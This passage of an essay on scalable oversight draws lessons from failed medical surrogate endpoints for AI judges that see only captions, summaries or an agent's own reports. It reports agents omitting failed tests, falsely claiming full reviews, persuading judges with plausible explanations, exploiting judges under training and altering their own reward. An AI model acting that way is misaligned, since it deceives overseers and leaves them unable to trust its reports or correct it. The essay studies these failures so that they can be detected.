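The problem extended beyond those two drugs. The investigators continued testing the third, moricizine, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the enrollment rules to select patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) reports similar results for moricizine. It also describes a trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a different channel in heart cells. That trial ended early because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

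### Cholesterol, bone density, blood sugar and tumour growth

People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks, so a drug that raises it seemed promising. Torcetrapib raised it by 72% in a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, all of whom also took a statin. It also lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 25%, so both surrogates suggested a benefit. But the death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib, and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher. The drug also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which may explain the harm. The investigators could not rule out that the drug's intended action was harmful too.

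Bone density was a similarly misleading surrogate in the study of fluoride for osteoporosis, a disease that thins the bones. In a four-year trial of 202 women, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% compared with placebo. The number of new spinal fractures was similar (163 with fluoride, 136 with placebo), but fractures elsewhere were three times as common with fluoride (72 against 24). The scans measured the bones' mineral content rather than their strength, and the new bone was probably weaker. Density also fell by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone, a loss that scanning only the spine would have missed. A Cochrane review also reports more fractures outside the spine with fluoride.

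In type 2 diabetes, the surrogate was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over two to three months. In observational studies, each additional percentage point was associated with a 12–14% higher risk of death. The ACCORD trial assigned 10,251 patients to intensive or standard treatment, and after a year their median levels were 6.4% and 7.5%, respectively. If the observational relationship had been causal, intensive treatment should have reduced deaths by about an eighth. Instead, 257 patients died with intensive treatment and 203 with standard treatment, a 22% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%).

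The trial's main paper, *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, gives no clear cause for the excess deaths. Dangerously low blood sugar was about three times as common with intensive treatment, but the investigators attributed only one death in each group to it. Intensive treatment also reduced nonfatal heart attacks, an outcome that matters to patients. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the difference in deaths from all causes did not last, although deaths from cardiovascular disease remained more common in the intensive-treatment group.

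The cancer drug bevacizumab (Avastin) failed less dramatically. In the E2100 trial, adding it to chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer lengthened median progression-free survival by 5.5 months. An advisory committee voted 5 to 4 against approval, partly because patients had not lived longer, but the FDA approved this use in February 2008 on condition that further trials confirm the benefit. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) reports that the gains in median progression-free survival in the new trials were 0.9, 1.2 and 2.9 months, depending on the chemotherapy. None of the four breast cancer trials showed longer overall survival, and between 0.8% and 1.2% of patients died from the drug's side effects.

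Pazdur offers a statistical reason for the shrinking gain. E2100 stopped early, with 65% of the planned events, and early estimates vary more, so the 5.5 months may have been high by chance. The surrogate was also a poor measure of how patients felt, because about 80% of the recorded progressions were based on measurable changes, mainly on scans, and many patients had few symptoms to begin with. The FDA's commissioner revoked the approval in November 2011 (The ASCO Post, *FDA Commissioner Announces Decision on Bevacizumab*), after the drug had been on the market for this use for almost four years.

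### The surrogate paradox

In CAST and the torcetrapib trial, the treatment improved a surrogate associated with better outcomes among patients but made the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The bevacizumab trials found no evidence that the drug shortened survival on average, so it is not an example.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways the surrogate paradox can arise. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and affect the outcome in others. According to the paper, the usual tests of a surrogate do not fully exclude the paradox.

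**A harm that bypasses the surrogate.** Suppose a treatment improves the surrogate by α, each unit of improvement is worth b on the true endpoint, and the treatment does harm h by other routes. Then

$$\text{effect on the true endpoint} = b\alpha - h$$

Suppose a drug improves the surrogate by α, each unit of improvement brings a benefit b of 1, and the drug also does a fixed harm h of 2. A drug that improves the surrogate by 3 has a net benefit of 1, and one that improves it by only 1 has a net harm of 1. When the harm is fixed, a larger gain on the surrogate still means a better net effect. But Buyse and colleagues point out in their 2022 review that harm may grow in proportion to the benefit, as it might if a stronger dose shrinks tumours more but is also more toxic. If h is 1.2α, the net effect is −0.2α, so the drugs that improve the surrogate most do the most net harm.

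A restricted judge faces a similar problem when an update improves what the representation shows but damages what it omits, as in the earlier example of a video model that gets worse at gestures.

A surrogate can predict an outcome without affecting it if both have the same cause. Suppose half of heart attack survivors have badly damaged hearts, with 30 extra beats an hour and a 10% risk of dying within a year, while the others have 6 extra beats an hour and a 2% risk. Extra beats would then predict death well, even if the damage caused both and the beats were harmless. A drug that stopped the beats without repairing the damage would save nobody, and any fatal side effect would make it harmful overall. Analysts can adjust for damage they have measured but, as Buyse and colleagues note, not for causes they don't know about.

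For a judge, the shared cause could be question difficulty. Answers to easy questions tend to be correct and also to look correct from a caption, so the two verdicts can agree across cases even if the caption judge would also pass a fluent wrong answer.

**Gains and losses in different patients.** Suppose a drug acts on two equally large groups. In one, it raises the surrogate S by 2, but S has no effect on the outcome T. In the other, it lowers S by 1, and T follows S one for one. The average effects are

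$$\Delta S = \frac{2 + (-1)}{2} = +0.5 \qquad\quad \Delta T = \frac{0 + (-1)}{2} = -0.5$$

Each unit of S raises T by half a unit on average, so an analyst working from averages would predict that the drug raises T by 0.25. But the drug does not raise T, even though it raises S on average and S raises T on average. This is called non-transitivity, and it can happen without any hidden harm or shared cause.

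An update could likewise make the model's answers sound more specific on questions where the captions can't show which answer is right, while making it worse at reading signs, which the captions do include. The overall score could then rise while accuracy fell, but scoring each kind of question separately would show the loss on signs.

Effects on a surrogate can fail to predict effects on survival because doctors change a patient's treatment in response to the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important reason for such failures. For example, if a tumour has not disappeared by the time of surgery, a doctor may prescribe a more aggressive drug afterwards. If one treatment clears fewer tumours than another, more of its patients then get the aggressive drug, and survival may end up equal for both treatments. This can hide the relationship between the effect on the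 surrogate and the effect on survival, even when the surrogate is perfect. The problem may be worse for markers that doctors measure repeatedly, such as traces of tumour DNA in the blood, because each result is another chance to change the treatment.

The same thing happens when an overseer acts on a restricted verdict before measuring the outcome. Suppose reviewers repair every answer that a caption judge rejects. Users may then be equally satisfied with a system that had 10% of its answers rejected and one that had 20% rejected, which makes a useful judge look uninformative. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing restricted and full-access verdicts on the original, unrepaired answers.

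### Ruling the paradox out

Three conditions are together enough to exclude the paradox. Let μ₀(s) be the average true outcome among cases with surrogate value s under the old treatment, and μ₁(s) the same average under the new one. The conditions are that μ₀(s) never falls as s rises, that the new treatment puts at least as large a share of cases above every cutoff on the surrogate, and that μ₁(s) is at least as high as μ₀(s) at every value. Then

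$$E[\mu_1(S_{\text{new}})] \ge E[\mu_0(S_{\text{new}})] \ge E[\mu_0(S_{\text{old}})]$$

The left-hand term is the average outcome under the new treatment, and the right-hand term is the average under the old one. The left inequality holds because cases with the same surrogate value do at least as well under the new treatment. The right inequality holds because the new treatment moves cases towards higher surrogate values, which are associated with better outcomes.

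An overseer can check all three conditions. Higher scores from the restricted judge should go with better full-access verdicts. The new system's scores should be at least as good as the old system's across the whole scale as well as on average. Among cases with the same score, the new system's cases should be at least as good under full access as the old system's. Missing information is most likely to break the last condition. That condition would fail if system B from the earlier example replaced system A, because B's passes were less often correct.

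The conditions for ruling out the surrogate paradox are stricter than necessary, so a violation does not prove that the paradox has occurred. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) also points out that conditions confirmed in one study rule out the paradox in a later one only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which it calls unlikely. An update that changes what captions leave out would change that relationship.

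Past trials can give a rough probability that a new treatment would improve the surrogate but worsen the true outcome. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a method for calculating it that treats the effects on the surrogate and the outcome as draws from a joint normal distribution. The probability depends on the typical size of those effects as well as their correlation.

Suppose treatments' gains on the surrogate average two standard deviations above zero, and their gains on the true endpoint average only half a standard deviation above zero. Even if the two gains have a correlation of 0.9, the next treatment has about a 29% chance of looking good and doing harm. If both gains average three standard deviations above zero, that chance is only about 0.1%, even with no correlation. The risk is then low only because almost every treatment works, and the surrogate contributes nothing. An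 overseer whose updates have nearly all been improvements should therefore be careful about crediting the judge for how few were harmful.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues also show that the risk can differ between groups of patients, so a trial with a different mix of patients may be riskier than past trials suggest. Averages can hide harm to individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of people for whom a good result on the surrogate could mask harm. That share matters more than the average to an overseer who acts on single verdicts.

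### Surrogates that held up

Trials of HIV drugs had to count AIDS cases and deaths until the late 1990s, when viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, replaced these endpoints. Murray, Elashoff and colleagues (1999) reported a combined analysis of several trials in *The Use of Plasma HIV RNA as a Study Endpoint in Efficacy Trials of Antiretroviral Drugs*. Patients whose viral load fell further and stayed low for longer were less likely to get worse. This held for different drugs and for patients at different stages of infection. The surrogate also had strong causal support, because the virus causes the disease and the drugs stop the virus from multiplying.

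Even viral load was an imperfect surrogate. In 2000 the HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group warned that two treatment comparisons could show similar differences in viral load after a few months but quite different effects on AIDS and death.

There is much more evidence for blood pressure. *Blood Pressure Lowering for Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 studies with 613,815 participants. Each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the risk of stroke by 27%, heart failure by 28% and death from any cause by 13%. Larger reductions brought proportionally larger benefits. The drugs worked in different ways, so the benefits probably didn't come from some other effect of one kind of drug. But equal reductions did not always bring equal benefits, since beta blockers prevented fewer strokes than other drugs and diuretics prevented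 more heart failure.

HDL cholesterol correlated with heart disease but had no comparable record of trials in which raising it prevented deaths. Buyse and colleagues list several cancer surrogates that collections of trials do support. One is disease-free survival after surgery for colon cancer, which researchers tested with data on 20,898 patients from 18 randomized trials. Another is survival without metastases in prostate cancer that has not spread. But in advanced cancer, tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival failed as surrogates for overall survival in most of the solid tumours studied this way.

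As surrogates, most caption judges are more like HDL cholesterol than blood pressure. Their developers can usually show agreement on single cases, but can seldom show that gains measured from captions in past updates turned out to be real.

### Approving first and confirming later

Regulators sometimes act on a surrogate before such a record exists. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval program has allowed drugs for serious conditions onto the market if they improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trials fail. Bevacizumab for breast cancer went through the whole process, from accelerated approval to withdrawal.

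*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) measured how often confirmation followed accelerated approval for 46 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still pending. Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality.

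The remaining 26 may include drugs that work, because some trials were unfinished and others may have been too small. But at least nine uses had gained regular approval without evidence of either benefit, partly because a second surrogate can serve as confirmation. Of the 48 uses that moved from accelerated to regular approval between 2013 and 2023, 21 did so based on progression-free survival and 19 based on overall survival. An overseer would make a similar mistake if it confirmed a caption judge's verdicts with a judge that reads a longer caption.

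A confirmatory trial may also never produce a result. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although none of the 11 members of its advisory committee had recommended approval. Biogen, the manufacturer, abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could establish whether the drug benefited patients.

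Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. Shahzad, Naci and Wagner (2023) found that the FDA reached a final decision sooner when the trial had begun before the accelerated approval, with no apparent change in the proportion of drugs that kept their approval. The FDA has been able to require an early start since the end of 2022. An overseer who deploys an update based on restricted verdicts could likewise start the full-access review before deployment and decide in advance which result would reverse the deployment.

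### Whether surrogates make treatments look better

Trials that use surrogates also tend to report larger effects. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013) compared 84 trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. Treatments lowered the odds of a bad result by an average of 49% in the surrogate trials and 24% in the others. After adjustment for differences between the trials, the ratio of the two odds ratios was 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04).

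The two groups of trials tested different treatments, so this does not show that surrogates exaggerate the benefit of any particular treatment. A surrogate may also respond more strongly than the clinical outcome without being flawed. For example, a drug acts on blood pressure fairly directly, but strokes have other causes that the drug doesn't affect.

A judge restricted to captions should tend to understate the gain from an update, because equal error rates on the old and new systems shrink the measured gain. If gains measured from captions are regularly larger than gains measured with full access, an overseer has reason to suspect something other than ordinary noise. The developers may have picked updates that happened to score well from captions, or trained the system on the caption judge's verdicts.

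## When the judged system shapes what the judge sees

Speech recognition software makes mistakes, but they don't depend on which verdict would favor the assistant in the recording. Much of the evidence that overseers read is less independent of the system being judged. For example, a coding agent may write the report on its own work, and its developers may then train it on a judge's verdicts about such reports. The more the judged system influences the representation, the less an earlier test of the judge shows about its current errors.

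### From an independent converter to training

The safest converter is one with no connection to the judged system, such as another company's transcription model. It may lose tone or gestures, but updating the judged system doesn't change how it converts a given recording.

A converter built on the same model as the judged system is riskier than a separate one, because both can misread the original in the same way. Suppose a model misreads 10% of images and answers wrongly whenever it does. A separate captioner that also misreads 10% of images, independently of the model, will repeat the mistake for at most a tenth of the wrong answers. If the model writes the captions itself and repeats 80% of its misreadings, the captions will support 80% of its wrong answers. Testing the judge with the separate captioner would not reveal this problem.

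Using the same model to write the intermediate representation and to judge the original can also make a validation look better than it should. In the video study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4V wrote the captions and also judged answers from the video frames. If it misread a video the same way both times, the judge that relied on the captions could agree with it on the mistake. The caption judge also received a reference answer that ChatGPT had written from the caption, so a captioning error could appear in both.

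When the judged system writes the representation, it also chooses what to include. An agent that ran 40 tests and saw 3 fail can report only the 37 that passed, and every statement in its report will be true. What the report leaves out depends on how well the work went, because an agent has more to omit after a bad job.

When developers train a system against the restricted judge, they sample many answers or reports, have the judge score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. This process also searches for whatever the judge approves, so any wording that leads the judge to pass answers or reports it should fail becomes more common.

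How much a report's words are worth as evidence depends on who or what wrote them. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its jobs, and a script adds "all tests passed" to the report only after a successful job. A judge that flags any report without this sentence catches every failure. Now suppose the agent writes the sentence itself, after every success and after 30% of failures. The judge then catches only 70% of failures. If training leads the agent to write the sentence every time, the judge catches none, and a job with the sentence has the same 90% chance of having succeeded as any job. In the notation used for sufficiency, P(Y | R(X)) depends on how R turns originals into words, so an overseer has to validate the judge again whenever the writer changes.

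### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a sceptical reader can sometimes get an interested party to reveal everything. In their argument, a seller knows the quality of a product and can stay silent about it but cannot lie.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and buyers pay the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with quality above 50 would do better to disclose it. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's product to be worth 25 on average, which gives everyone above 25 a reason to disclose. The price of a silent seller's product falls to 12.5 and eventually to zero. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It ends with buyers correctly assuming that a silent seller's product has the lowest possible quality.

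Unravelling depends on several premises, and ordinary summaries don't meet most of them. If they met them all, an overseer would hardly need the original. For example, a judge given a total of 40 tests and a summary reporting that 37 had passed would treat the other 3 as failures, so the agent would gain nothing by leaving them out.

An agent's silence reveals little unless the reader can verify the agent's statements, because an agent that can make false claims without penalty has no need to stay silent. Most summaries are free text, and the study of overclaiming found that agents that left required files unread often reported a full review anyway. An overseer can make some statements verifiable by attaching the test program's own output or having software check each quotation. These checks establish that a statement is accurate, but the agent may still have picked it from a mostly unfavourable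 record.

The judge must also know what the agent could have disclosed. Suppose agents run a security scan on 30% of jobs, a third of the scans find a flaw, and agents report only the clean scans. A summary that mentions no scan could come from the 70% of jobs without a scan or the 10% where the scan found a flaw, so the probability of a known flaw is only 12.5%. If the judge knows that a scan took place, its absence from the summary means it found a flaw. A separate list of the scans that ran, even without their results, would be enough for the judge to make this inference.

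Disclosure must also be easy. A seller has only one number to reveal, but a summary of a 100,000-token record has to leave out nearly everything, so a judge that treated every omission as bad news would fail every summary. An overseer can instead list in advance a few facts that every summary must state, and fail any summary that omits one. Unravelling can then work, but only for those facts.

Finally, the agent can disclose only the problems it knows about. If it misread a file and didn't notice, it can't disclose the mistake, however sceptical the judge is.

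### Explanations that sound right

AI judges also tend to become less sceptical when an answer comes with an explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main test had 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to invent details. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and the explanations. The judges saw each answer both with and without an explanation, and nothing else changed.

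Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points when each answer came with a plain justification, and by 13.8 points when it came with the reasoning that had produced it. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective, lowering the rate by 12.5 points. Judges accepted answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" 36–39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added.

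The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without one. Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, d′, from its threshold for acceptance, c:

$$d' = z(w) - z(r) \qquad\quad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(w) + z(r)\,]$$

Here w is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, r is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Plain justifications lowered c by 0.39 on average, which means the judges became more lenient. They had no clear effect on d′, which measures how well the judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

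This leniency is easy to miss in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points, but it matters a lot when comparing systems. At these average rates, a system that is right half the time would score 67% without explanations and 79% with them, even though its answers are the same. An update that only teaches a system to explain itself would look like a large improvement, because the judge's error rates would differ between the two versions.

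The judges paid attention to what the explanations said. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation from a different question, the judges rejected 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of right ones. Generic text that gave no specific support made them only slightly stricter, with 45.5% of wrong answers rejected. They seem to have checked explanations against the answer more carefully than against the picture. Their weak response to generic text is a poor sign for unravelling, which needs a judge that becomes much more suspicious when an explanation offers no evidence.

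All these judges could see the image. Cai and colleagues also tested 11 of them with a blank image instead, so those judges had only the question, the answer and any explanation.

| What the 11 judges received | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Real image, no explanation | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Real image, plain justification | 25.7% | 12.8% |
| Blank image, no explanation | 59.9% | 54.3% |
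| Blank image, plain justification | 37.1% | 29.6% |

With a blank image, the judges rejected more answers but could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones. Adding a justification lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.8 points, compared with 16.9 points with the real image. The gap between their rejection rates for wrong and right answers widened only from 5.6 to 7.5 points, so the justifications made the judges much more accepting while adding little usable information. A judge that reads only an agent's account of its own work is in a similar position, although a good account would contain more evidence than these justifications did.

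The averages hide large differences between judges. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected over 80% of answers, right or wrong, with or without a justification, which is sensible for a judge with no evidence. Gemma 3 12B rejected 60.4% of wrong answers without a justification but only 15.6% with one. With real images, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected wrong answers more often when they came with a justification.

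A system can also influence a judge by pointing at part of the original. In a separate test on everyday photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object named in the wrong answer, which was a real object in the photograph, the figure fell to 50.3%.

The main questions were hard for these judges, who answered only about half of them correctly on their own. But the effect also appeared on an easier set that they answered with 93.2% accuracy, where persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from about 84% to 77%. Changing the judges' instructions helped only a little. Ten judges given persuasive explanations rejected 24.4% of wrong answers, and telling them to accept answers conservatively raised this to 30.4%, still below the 40.2% they rejected without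 explanations.

If the verdict concerns only the final answer, an overseer can remove the system's explanation before judging. That isn't possible when the system's account of its work is the only evidence the overseer has.

### Letting an opponent quote the rest

An overseer who can't tell what an account leaves out can have another AI system point it out. In *debate*, two AI systems with access to the original argue for opposite answers, and a judge chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The stories were typically about 7,000 tokens long, and the debaters argued for three rounds using at most 900 words in total.

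Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only those. The marked quotations are the verifiable statements that unravelling needs. The judge does not know what else the story contains, but the opposing debater makes up for this. If one debater quotes a character's promise and leaves out the next line, in which the character breaks it, the other debater has a strong incentive to quote that line.

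Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Help the judge received | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered most of what the judge had lost by not reading it.

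Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate. An agent's report on its own work is closer to a lone adviser's argument, so making such reports more convincing could easily make the judge's verdicts worse.

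*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks and other models. When judges could not see the source article, they did better with debate than with a single adviser. All but the weakest judge also did better with debate than with no help. Every judge did best when it read the article.

An agent usually argues for the answer it believes, so Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. On the hidden-article tasks, it chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge that always followed it would score 88% and catch none of its mistakes. Across the tasks, the judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. They caught many more mistakes when an opponent challenged the chosen answer, but they also rejected more correct answers. On the hidden-article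 tasks, the judges were more accurate overall with the lone adviser, but that would be a bad reason to prefer a lone adviser if the overseer mainly wants to catch errors.

Two studies from 2026 help explain when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see the whole task, either a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and in the debate condition a critic said whether it agreed. Adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

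The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing that didn't benefit, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, as it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's opening statement, so a single critique may be enough and would take less computation. With only five pairings, these conditions are a well-supported hypothesis rather than a rule.

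When the judge's access is restricted, a critic with full access will often meet the first of these conditions, because it has seen evidence the judge lacks. The second is harder to meet, because the judge can't check a claim against a record it can't open. Verified quotations help, and so would letting the judge open the passages the critic cites.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges knew less than the debaters, but no source was hidden from them. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. An accuracy of 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements, but combining the verdicts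 of several people, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%.

When AI judges were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, several models barely changed, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These results suggest that the large gain for AI judges in 2024 came mainly from debate bringing them hidden evidence. That is encouraging for an overseer with a restricted judge, because such a judge lacks that evidence. But an overseer shouldn't expect debate to help an AI judge that already has the evidence and reasons badly about it.

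### Training on the judge's verdicts

Zhang and colleagues' caption judge agreed with GPT-4V just over 70% of the time, excluding ties, but the check was fairly small. The researchers asked GPT-4V to score two answers for each of 600 videos. The service's filter blocked some requests, which left 490 videos with scores for both answers. The check included only pairs in which the caption judge had preferred one answer.

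The model gave all of these answers before it was trained on the caption judge's preferences. The check is therefore weak evidence of how often the judge errs on answers the model gives after training, and even near-perfect agreement would not have guaranteed the judge's accuracy on those later answers.

Suppose a caption judge scores a model's answers out of 5. Of these answers, 60% are right and score 4, 38% are wrong and score 2, and 2% are wrong but score 5 because they include an invented detail that sounds convincing to anyone who hasn't seen the video. With a pass mark of 3, the judge's verdict is correct for 98% of answers. Now suppose the developers independently sample several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score.

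| Answers sampled per question | Average score of the kept answer | Kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.26 | 60% |
| 4 | 4.04 | 90% |
| 16 | 4.28 | 72% |
| 64 | 4.73 | 27% |

Light selection on the judge's score improves accuracy a lot, because it mostly removes answers that are wrong and look wrong. With more selection, rare convincing mistakes make up a growing share of the selected answers. The score keeps rising while accuracy falls below where it started. This is a case of the surrogate paradox, and it happens without any change to the judge or the captions.

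If a share b of the original answers are convincing mistakes, the share after choosing the best of n is at most

$$1 - (1-b)^n \le nb$$

Initial agreement limits the damage from a small amount of selection. If 2% of the original answers are convincing mistakes, selecting from 4 samples can raise their share of the kept answers to at most 8%. With 64 samples, the limit nb is above 100% and therefore useless. Training can go further, because it can make a model produce answers that it almost never gave before, and a check on the old answers doesn't limit how common those answers become. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, as Zhang and colleagues did. This slows the process but doesn't make the judge right about the new answers.

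Nothing suggests that Zhang and colleagues' model reached the point where accuracy falls. Its 8.1-point improvement on three older tests is probably at least partly real, since those tests had short reference answers that did not depend on the new captions. The improvement ranged from 7.2 to 9.9 points across three versions of the ChatGPT grader, but switching versions changed the trained model's own score by up to 11 points, and none of the graders saw the videos. A better check would have been to repeat the comparison with GPT-4V, or preferably with people, on the trained model's answers.

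Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, which Carro and colleagues attribute to Kenton and others, training with debate reduced *reward hacking* (earning a reward without doing what it is meant to encourage) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. An opposing debater therefore seems to make a judge harder to exploit, but not safe to train against.

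Training a system with an easily fooled caption judge may also cause problems outside the task that the captions cover. Kenton and colleagues (2024) cite work by Denison and others in which models that learned simple exploits, such as telling users what they want to hear, went on to more serious ones, including altering their own reward.

### Rewarding useful evidence

Developers can also train the system that writes the representation, and reward it for helping a reader reach the correct answer instead of for winning approval. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to describe whatever in an image was needed to answer a given question. A separate text-only model, the *blind reader*, received the question and the description but never saw the image. The reward for each description was the product of three factors:

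$$\text{reward} = s \times h \times \gamma$$

The first factor, s, is 1 if the blind reader answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The second, h, is 0 if the description gives away the answer and 1 otherwise. The last, γ, slightly reduces the reward for repetitive text. For each question, the model wrote several descriptions, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

This is close to a direct reward for sufficiency, because a description is rewarded only if someone without the image can use it. Unlike a reward for a judge's approval, it gives zero to a description that leads the reader confidently to a wrong answer, since the developers already know the right one. Liu and colleagues also favoured questions that a reader could not reliably answer without the image, so a useless description is less likely to be rewarded for a lucky guess.

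The penalty for giving away the answer is less secure, because the blind reader itself decides whether a description does so. Suppose the model is asked which city a photograph shows, and it recognizes Paris from a street sign. It could write that the Eiffel Tower is visible in the background. The reader would answer "Paris", and might well find no leak because the description never names the city. The description would then earn the full reward even if the tower isn't in the picture. The formula doesn't check whether a description is true, so training could favour invented evidence for correct answers.

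An overseer using this method would need questions with known answers to train the describer, but could then apply it to new cases. The describer should not see the answer under judgment, and should preferably come from a different model than the system being judged. Someone who can see the images should check a sample of the descriptions for invented details, because the blind reader can't detect them.

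## Checking the restricted judge against full access

An overseer who can get full access to even 1% of cases can use them to correct the restricted judge's results on the rest. The restricted judge reads every case. The overseer then draws a random *audit sample* of these cases, and a full-access judge gives a second verdict on each one.

The overseer should draw the sample after the judged system has finished its work, so that the system can't behave differently on audited cases. The full-access judge should not see the restricted judge's verdict, because it could sway its own verdict. If a company deletes its recordings after 30 days, the overseer has to draw the sample before then.

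### Correcting the overall rate

Suppose a restricted judge reads summaries of 100,000 agent records and flags 2.0% of them for misconduct. A full-access judge then reads 1,000 of the records in full.

| 1,000 audited records | Full access flags | Full access passes |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted judge flags | 16 | 3 |
| Restricted judge passes | 10 | 971 |

In the audit sample, the restricted judge flags 19 records and the full-access judge flags 26, so the restricted rate is 0.7 percentage points too low. Adding this difference to the uncorrected rate of 2.0% gives 2.7%, or about 2,700 records instead of 2,000.

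Statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. Let S be the restricted verdict and T the full-access verdict, with 1 now meaning a flag. With N cases in all and n in the audit,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all cases}} S_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audit}} (T_j - S_j)$$

If the audit sample is random, this estimate of the full-access rate is unbiased however bad the restricted judge is. When N is much larger than n, its standard error is close to

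$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T-S)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01295}{1000}} \approx 0.36 \text{ percentage points}$$

The overseer could ignore the restricted verdicts and use the audit alone, for an estimate of 2.6% with a standard error of 0.50 points. The corrected estimate is more precise because T − S is zero for 987 of the 1,000 records. To match that precision without the restricted judge, the overseer would have to audit about 1,950 records.

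Survey statisticians developed the difference estimator in the 1970s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with a machine-learning model in the role of the restricted judge. The paper notes that its estimator of an average is the difference estimator. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) sets out the equivalence in detail and argues that users of prediction-powered inference should borrow survey statisticians' tools for designing samples and checking errors. Opinion researchers now use the method too. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) combines a large file of predicted answers with a smaller survey of real people, and warns against trusting an average of predictions alone.

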